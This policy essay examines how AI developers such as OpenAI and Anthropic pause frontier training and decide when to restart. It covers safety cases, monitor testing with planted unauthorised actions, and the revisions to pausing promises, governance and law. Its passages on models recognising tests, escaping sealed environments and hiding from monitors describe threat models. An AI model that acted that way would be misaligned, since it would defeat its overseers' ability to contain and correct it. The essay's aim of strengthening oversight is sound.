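One way to notice that a model suspects a test is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. That method may be getting weaker. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how well people could monitor the chain of thought of Astra-class models. The three are safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, and Korbak had worked on finding the cause of the drop.

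Testing the safeguards separately from the model helps because the results don't depend on the model under investigation behaving naturally. A tester can insert unauthorised actions into records of ordinary sessions and count how many the monitoring system catches, or set other agents to attack the sealed environment, as OpenAI did in the autumn. The rule of three still applies, so 3,000 planted actions without a miss would put the monitor's miss rate below 1 in 1,000, at least for actions like the planted ones. A capable model might do something the testers never thought to plant, so a cautious condition would also require the work to restart in stages, with a count of what the monitors find during the early ones, when the model is doing real work.

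### Safety cases

Justifying a restart takes several tests of this kind together, and a safety case is a way to combine them. It begins with a claim, such as "this training run will not lead to a model gaining access to outside systems", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Here, the smaller claims could be that the model rarely tries to get out, that the sealed environment usually holds if it does try, and that if the environment fails, a monitor raises an alarm and someone stops the run in time.

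Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model tries to escape in 1 task in 100, the environment fails to contain 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If the safeguards fail independently, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 task in 100,000. But they may not fail independently, because a model skilled enough to break through the environment may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor missed every such escape, the figure would be 1 in 10,000. A good safety case has to include an argument for independence, and a critic would do well to examine that argument first.

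The method doesn't specify how safe a system must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires a system to be "acceptably safe" to deploy in its context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions about development as well as deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development, so it would apply to a restart. It uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing unacceptable risk. Both phrasings are sensible, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. If the company decides that after it has written its argument, the reasoning becomes circular again.

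OpenAI's September guidelines describe procedure in more detail than anything it had published before a restart. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes the steps. Before a frontier RL run starts or continues, the training team documents its case on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

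Under the guidelines, once the run is under way, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The company stores records of its agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, and teams watch for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The company also needs a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on the safety case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

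The guidelines cover only some of the eight parts. Their scope is clear because they apply to any frontier RL run. They identify the reviewers by job, and auditors should get enough access to verify the argument. But they set no pass mark. Monitoring should have "high recall", meaning that it catches most of the misbehaviour it looks for, but the Chinese account gives no figure. Nor do the guidelines limit how many times a team may revise and resubmit its case. The public would get findings after an investigation into serious misbehaviour, but isn't promised the safety case before training resumes.

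The individual vetoes are valuable even without a pass mark, because several people must agree to a restart. But everyone who can block the run or write a dissenting report works for OpenAI. Wang, one of the three researchers it dismissed, had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. Whoever is right, the usefulness of dissenting reports depends on how willing staff are to dissent, and outsiders who never see the reports can't judge how willing they are.

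OpenAI acknowledged that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI says that by November it had nonetheless introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Outsiders would learn more about the next restart from a published summary of one case, including the threshold the reviewers applied, than from another set of guidelines.

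### Shared thresholds and perplexity

A company that sets itself a strict threshold may fall behind one that doesn't. To address this, OpenAI wants developers to adopt the same thresholds. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. At the end of November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal.

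OpenAI proposed two principles. Developers should accept limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, can exceed human abilities, and those limits should change as safety methods and human abilities improve. Moving past each threshold should require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post left out where that threshold should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

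To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. At each step in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, or exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*) for *N* pieces. If a model gave three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options.

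OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores the week before. Perplexity has the advantage of giving a single number on a continuous scale for any model that assigns probabilities to text. But scores are comparable only if developers use the same text, measure it in the same units, keep it out of training data and agree on which version of a model to test. Reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI intends perplexity to be used alongside other tests, which would reduce this problem.

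Even a perfect measure of capability could show only when a model needs stronger safeguards, not whether the company has built them. If OpenAI puts a model in a sealed environment, adds a monitor and halves the number of staff who can use it, for example, the model's perplexity stays the same.

The monitoring test is the more promising part of the proposal for anyone writing a restart condition. People can plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it a monitor finds, so a shared pass mark is at least possible. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes a limit with no starting value, but it gives too little weight to the requirement to demonstrate safeguards before going further. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer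 if anyone wrote down what counts as a demonstration.

Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a trigger set at that level would have missed them. This is a strong argument for measuring what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Like perplexity, though, measuring capabilities helps to decide when a developer should stop but not when it may restart.

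### Has anyone written a pass mark for safeguards?

The critics who raised the circularity problem also looked for a figure for what would have to be true before work could resume. They searched the developers' own frameworks, METR's comparison of them, research on safety cases and the European Union's code of practice, and found none. Every number that a company had committed to in advance described the capability that would force it to act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, offered a method and some proposals. The critics counted that as progress but thought much more was needed.

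Some proposals come close to a restart condition that outsiders could check. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested two thresholds, with a higher bar for resuming work than the one that triggers a stop. This is a good design because a model that has only just dropped back below the trigger could easily cross it again. But they did not define adequate safeguards for each capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arrived at a similar structure and said more research was needed to determine which precautions are adequate.

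The clearest exception is theft, for which RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind relate their security commitments to these levels. RAND could write them because it based each level on how capable an intruder the defences should withstand, from amateurs up to the best-resourced states. For most levels, a company can hire people to attack with that degree of capability and see whether they get in.

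The same approach might work for containing a model during training. A company could promise that the training environment will withstand a named team of attackers for a fixed number of days, with the company's strongest available model helping the attackers, instead of promising only that the environment will be adequate. A comparable standard for alignment would be much harder to write, because no hired team can stand in for the model's own inclinations. A restart condition may therefore have firm numbers for containment and monitoring and a more tentative number for the model's behaviour.

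Governments could also require triggers to be paired with safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, modeled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal doesn't yet contain the standards, but it would make the agencies, rather than the company waiting to restart, responsible for writing both the triggers and the safeguards.

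### Can anyone fix the test in advance?

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the right test before the problem appears. The pause that OpenAI disclosed in July is an example, because the long-running model had failed in ways the company's existing tests missed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also supports the objection. The UK institute wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were now emerging during development itself. It plans to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements. A company that fixed its test too early might spend months satisfying a condition that had little to do with the danger it later found.

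This objection rules out a complete test, but a company could still set a minimum. It would only need to know that a model that fails isn't ready, even if it can't be sure that a model that passes is safe. Before giving the long-running model back to its staff, OpenAI could have promised to show that the new monitor caught every serious action in a stated number of replayed sessions, and to publish the count. OpenAI ran the replays anyway, so this promise would have required no new science, and readers would have known what "considerably more" meant.

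A company can also set the testing procedure before it knows what the test will contain. It can name the tester, limit the number of attempts and promise to publish failures while the tester is still choosing the tasks. If a pause begins unexpectedly, the company could announce the procedure on the first day and the pass mark after its investigation finds the cause, as long as it publishes the pass mark before the results.

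A company that knows what a test contains would train for it, as happens in education. This could happen without anyone intending it, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. A model that has practised on the test tasks may have learned little else. Outsiders need to know the rules of the test but not the questions, so a tester can keep the tasks sealed and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them beforehand, a short code that changes if anyone alters the tasks. After the test, an auditor with access to the tasks can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody swapped in easier ones. Fresh tasks cost money and each set loses value after use, which is another reason to allow few attempts.

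A company may also come to treat the minimum as the target. A team that has passed the published test may feel entitled to restart, and a manager with doubts may find it harder to object once the company has met its own condition. The individual vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines are a good answer to this. If a restart requires both a passing score and every reviewer's agreement, reviewers cannot approve a model that failed, but they can still stop one that passed for the wrong reasons.

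A company that fixes a minimum can still respond to what it learns during the pause. Suppose that halfway through, the tester finds that the model recognises a third of the sealed tasks. The company can add a requirement, such as a staged restart with closer monitoring, and publish the reason. Few people would accuse it of bad faith for making its own restart harder. They would be more likely to do so if it loosened the condition, but the public can only tell whether a change tightens or loosens the condition if the company wrote down the original terms.

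## What stops a company from rewriting its own conditions?

A company that has stopped training can resume by meeting its restart condition or by replacing that condition with an easier one. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own safety frameworks and can change them.

A company may be tempted to rewrite its conditions even if it was sincere when it set them. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's better choice. A promise to pause has the same problem. While no model has reached the trigger, the company gains trust from the promise and gives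 up almost nothing. When a model does reach the trigger and a rival pulls ahead, the company has to give up much more to keep its promise. Outsiders can foresee this too, and may give the promise little weight unless breaking it would harm the company.

### How the pausing promises changed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first took effect in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

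| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below | Capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
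| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers do not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause and kept two narrower promises that depend on competitors | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace |

Before 2026, Anthropic mostly loosened the tests and safeguards and left the promise to pause in place. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the security standard in the same month that the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. Anthropic may well have had a sound reason, but the timing would look the same if it had weakened a standard it was about to miss.

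Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, and RAND had described its own top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

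Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that the situation the company feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company foresaw that it would be tempted to break its promise and withdrew it early. This was more honest than waiting until a model had crossed the threshold, but it also showed that the promise had never really bound the company. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises.

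The two remaining promises are in an appendix that is still part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The first applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then delay development until its own safeguards match theirs.

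Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is the most likely case, and the one in which a company would be most tempted to break its word. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that isn't a promise to pause.

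OpenAI left its promise to pause at the Critical level in place but added an exception in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism.

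These conditions are better than an open-ended right to rewrite. OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the exception without saying so, and a rival's release is public, whereas Anthropic has to judge what its competitors will soon develop in private. But one careless release by any frontier developer could be enough to let OpenAI use the exception, and the minimum level of protection would then fall towards that developer's. OpenAI would also carry out all the checks itself.

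OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in September 2026 that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI can change that requirement. Lehane also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Such standards would reduce a company's temptation to change its own requirement, because a rival under the same rule would gain less from that company's pause.

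### Raising the cost of a rewrite

A notice period is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one. Anthropic publishes a new version of its RSP on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company with that rule could weaken a restart condition, resume training and explain itself a month later. If changes took effect only 30 days after publication, and work stayed paused until then, staff and outsiders could object before it resumed.

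A company should be able to tighten a condition immediately, but someone has to decide which changes count as tightening. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That wording could describe a stricter threshold or a looser one. A simple rule would require notice for every change to a restart condition except one that only adds a requirement.

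Publishing the old and new text side by side makes a rewrite harder to miss, though it doesn't prevent one. Anthropic's policy page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the version that dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up comparison would have been nearly unreadable. A table listing each old promise, what replaced it and why would have been more useful.

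Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. For a goal about finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, the archive gives the date of the original wording (19 February 2026), the target date (1 January 2027) and the completion date (6 October 2026). If Anthropic archived restart conditions the same way, it would struggle to soften one unnoticed.

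A company could also give an independent body a veto over amendments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI presents material changes in its governance framework to a board committee "for oversight". Neither consultation nor oversight amounts to a veto. Even a veto would offer little protection if the company could replace the people who held it.

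A company can deposit money with a third party as a bond, which it loses if it restarts development before meeting the original condition. Because the terms are in a contract, the company can't escape them by editing its own policy. Suppose an early restart is worth *G* to the company, the bond is worth *B*, and the chance that the third party learns of the breach is *q*. The bond deters a company that cares only about money if *qB* is greater than *G*. If an early restart is worth $500 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the bond must exceed $2 billion.

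An early restart becomes more valuable when a rival pulls ahead, so a bond that looked large when the company signed the contract may later be too small to deter one. Tying the amount to revenue would help a little. A rival that stood to receive the forfeited money would have a reason to make false accusations, while losing the money would hurt the company's leaders less if it went to a safety charity they already wanted to support.

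The company could put something it needs in escrow instead of money. For example, it could encrypt every saved copy of the paused model and give an outside holder part of the key. Even if the company then rewrote its policy, it could not continue that training run without the holder. This works only if the company has kept no unencrypted copy and training a replacement from scratch would take longer than waiting.

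Contracts could entitle customers to a refund if the company resumed development under weaker conditions than those it had published when they signed. The company would find it hard to renegotiate with thousands of customers. But most customers want the better model sooner, so they have little reason to enforce the clause. A hospital or government department that feared an unreliable model might be more willing to enforce it.

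### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

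SB 53 doesn't require a company to promise a pause, and it sets no terms for resuming development after one. If a company put a restart condition in its SB 53 framework, it would have to follow the condition until it amended the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both put their pausing promises elsewhere. Anthropic's is in its RSP, which is separate from its SB 53 documents. OpenAI's clause about the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*, not in the governance framework it wrote for the law. The separation has an ordinary explanation, since the voluntary documents go beyond the law in places. Still, a company that broke or rewrote its voluntary promise would not automatically violate SB 53.

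The law could be more useful against a fake pause. If a company announced that it had stopped training for safety reasons but kept training, the attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. However, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and a $1 million fine would be less than a thousandth of one percent of that. The computing threshold may also limit the law, since by Jared Kaplan's account most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Anthropic nonetheless treats the law as applying to the company and publishes a framework to comply.

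The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, comes much closer to governing a restart. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going on. That is effectively a restart condition, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them. A company that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days. So a regulator would learn of a rewrite quickly, even if the public saw only a summary.

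The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which might change the company's decision. But the Act covers models placed on the EU market, and a company could argue that a paused research model is not one of them.

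Regulators have also used ordinary consumer law against companies that rewrote their own terms. In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data customers had provided under the old ones. With a promise to pause, it is less obvious who relies on the terms, but employees may. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

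If a restart led to harm, injured people could sue for negligence and cite the abandoned condition as evidence that the company knew what reasonable care involved. Amodei wants to preserve such claims. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. But people can sue for negligence only after the harm, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish vaguer conditions to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

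### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing has brought some of its safety statements under stricter law. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a document called an S-1 with the US securities regulator. If the final version contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, people who bought the shares can sue, generally without having to prove that the company intended to mislead them. The legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover a first sale of shares.

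In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of a passage in Anthropic's S-1 about an RSP threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

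Investors therefore learned of an important safety decision that readers of the policy page did not. The regulator keeps every version on public file, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the decision, because the company has not published the forecasts behind it.

The filing did not commit Anthropic to stopping anything. Under the RSP, meeting this threshold leads to ambitious security research, fuller records of AI development and more systematic tests of model behavior. Version 3.0 also tied the phrase "highly capable" to this threshold, so the determination may satisfy half of the appendix's first scenario, but the other half still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close.

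Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He set that condition in an essay, so Anthropic could relax it without amending the RSP.

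Securities law protects investors, and investors may prefer an early restart. If a company breaks its restart condition and the share price rises, shareholders have no loss to sue over. They have a better case if the company falsely told them that training had stopped and the price fell when the truth came out. A securities filing is better at discouraging lies about a pause than at making a company keep its restart condition.

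Under the same law, a company benefits more from warnings than from promises, because it is harder to sue over a risk it has already described. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own. A filing could usefully record what a company stopped, when it stopped and on what terms it would resume, but it is unlikely to contain a new promise that requires sacrifice.

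### Would stricter promises mean fewer pauses?

If breaking a promise has serious consequences, a company may promise less or avoid announcing a pause. Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. The company withdrew its strictest promise partly because it doubted it could ever meet the terms.

Strict conditions can also distort the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means stopping work, the people deciding have a strong reason to conclude that the model falls just short. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not use the finding to avoid writing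 one. But a decision that depends so heavily on judgement would come under great pressure if crossing the threshold meant a long halt.

All of Anthropic's known stops in 2026 came after it had dropped its general promise to pause. In November it also declared that a threshold had been met, when doing so would not automatically trigger a halt. Both facts fit the objection but are weak evidence for it, because models became much more capable during the year and the summer's incidents gave the company new reasons to stop.

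An expiry date can make a strict promise easier to accept. A company that won't bind itself forever might do so for six months. But the promise may lapse just before the model that would have tested it, and the company knows its own training schedule better than anyone else. It would help if the promise could not expire during a pause, though the company could still delay declaring a pause until the promise had run out.

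A company could also promise to pause unless named rivals fail to match its terms by a fixed date. This is narrower than OpenAI's exception, because a careless developer outside the named group could not release the company from its promise. But any named rival could end the promise by doing nothing, and if each company waits for the others to go first, none of them will pause. Checking whether rivals have matched the terms would also be hard. Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether its scenarios apply. Competitors who negotiate matching terms might need antitrust advice.

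Regulators could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly admits it has broken its condition or can no longer meet it. That would encourage honesty, but a company might restart early, confess the same day, accept the reduced penalty and keep its lead. To prevent this, the reduction should apply only if the company stops the work again.

A notice period avoids some of these problems because it lets the company change its mind. The company could loosen its restart condition for any reason, but it would have to publish the new text and keep the work stopped for 30 days afterward. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the current race, so 30 days would matter, but a company could accept a limited delay more easily than a permanent commitment. A company could exploit the rule by giving notice on the first day of every pause, so that the 30 days ran while it was making repairs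 anyway. Requiring it to publish the evidence behind each change would make that harder, since it would have little evidence on the first day.

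## Could a board or trust decide when training restarts?

A notice period slows a company that wants to loosen its restart condition, but somebody still has to decide whether the company has met it. In the pauses of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named who had made that decision. Each already has a body meant to guard its public mission, and could let that body decide without a new law. Outsiders would have good reason to trust the body's decision if it passed six tests.

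- **Veto.** Paused work stays paused until the body approves a restart. If the body can only advise, or has to step in to prevent a restart, the company can resume while the members are still arranging a meeting.
- **Staff.** The body employs people who can read training logs and find mistakes in a test.
- **Raw results.** Those people can get complete records, including failed tests and internal objections, without asking management to choose what they see.
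- **Secure members.** Management cannot dismiss members or arrange their replacement.
- **No financial stake.** Members neither gain from an early restart nor lose from a late one.
- **Publication.** The body has to publish what it decided and why.

The tests depend on each other. A committee with a veto but no staff would have to approve work it couldn't assess. If it had excellent staff but no veto, the company could ignore its finding that a restart was unsafe.

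### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman among its leaders. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the other members included the company's chief scientist and head of security, and that the committee would first spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. Management was therefore largely reviewing itself. Altman left the committee later that year. The four remaining members were all directors: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who became chair; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

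The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company and the committee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Critics of the restructuring thought these commitments made a difference. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

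The committee's clearest power is over releases. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

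Whether this right covers training is less certain. The memorandum puts the committee in charge of overseeing safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and ties the approval right to that role. Restarting a run that OpenAI stopped for safety reasons is a safety decision about development, so the committee has a good argument that OpenAI needs its approval. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum treats halting a release as the most drastic measure and never mentions halting a training run. It could also point out that the approval right is meant to be consistent with practice before the restructuring. The practice OpenAI described in 2024 concerned launches, which the committee could delay "along with the full board".

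Internal use is somewhat easier to include, because OpenAI calls it internal deployment and the memorandum does not limit "deployment" to customers. But the explicit power to halt applies to a "release", which is an odd word for giving a model to one's own staff. The Delaware terms reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* use almost the same language. Neither state's terms mention restarts.

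The contract might settle all this, but OpenAI has not published it. In a September audit of the undertakings, Not For Private Gain (2026) added that OpenAI had not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject recommended safeguards, while the committee "provides oversight". As of September, the company had not updated that text to reflect the powers in the memorandum. Its guidelines for training runs give the individual vetoes to senior employees. A manager could plausibly follow the whole written procedure for a restart without asking the committee for anything.

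The committee has an unusually strong right to staff. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". If he sees the division of labour that way, he is unlikely to be pressing for a team of auditors.

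Much of the committee's information also seems to come through management. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives all the safety material its directors do, but management has usually summarised that material before directors see it. The memorandum doesn't give him a right to logs or unedited test results. He can still ask for them, and he testified that the committee's requests for more data had sometimes delayed a release. Embedded evaluators could give the committee results that management had not selected.

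The undertakings protect the committee's authority better than they protect its members' seats. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes what the committee can do, but the memorandum doesn't restrict who may remove a member. Altman sits on the nonprofit's board, and in September every other director except Kolter sat on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, which appears to meet the requirement. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so the committee now has a second member who can follow a technical argument about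 training.

To limit the influence of money, the memorandum allows the company's board to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the same rule covers the committee's decisions. The duty is strict, but it still allows members to have a financial stake. Seven years' salary or a large customer contract can influence someone who sincerely believes they are thinking only about humanity. According to Not For Private Gain, two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

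The nonprofit itself has a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion. If a long pause cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on medical research. A director could honestly see that as harm to the mission. This argument would be tempting, even though the rule probably forbids it, because the nonprofit is a stockholder and the directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests.

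The committee has no duty to publish its decisions. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. The public got an answer in May 2026 only because he had to testify in the Musk case, where he said the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. That is decent evidence that the committee exercises some oversight. But he did not identify the models, and "request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require". Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the committee insists on something that management opposes.

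### What the committee did in 2026

The committee's known role in the year's pauses is small. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, it announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", but reviewing an incident is different from deciding what may resume after it. OpenAI's August post about its two-week halt and the workloads it had already restarted mentions neither the committee nor the board. The committee may have approved every step in private, but no public record shows that it did.

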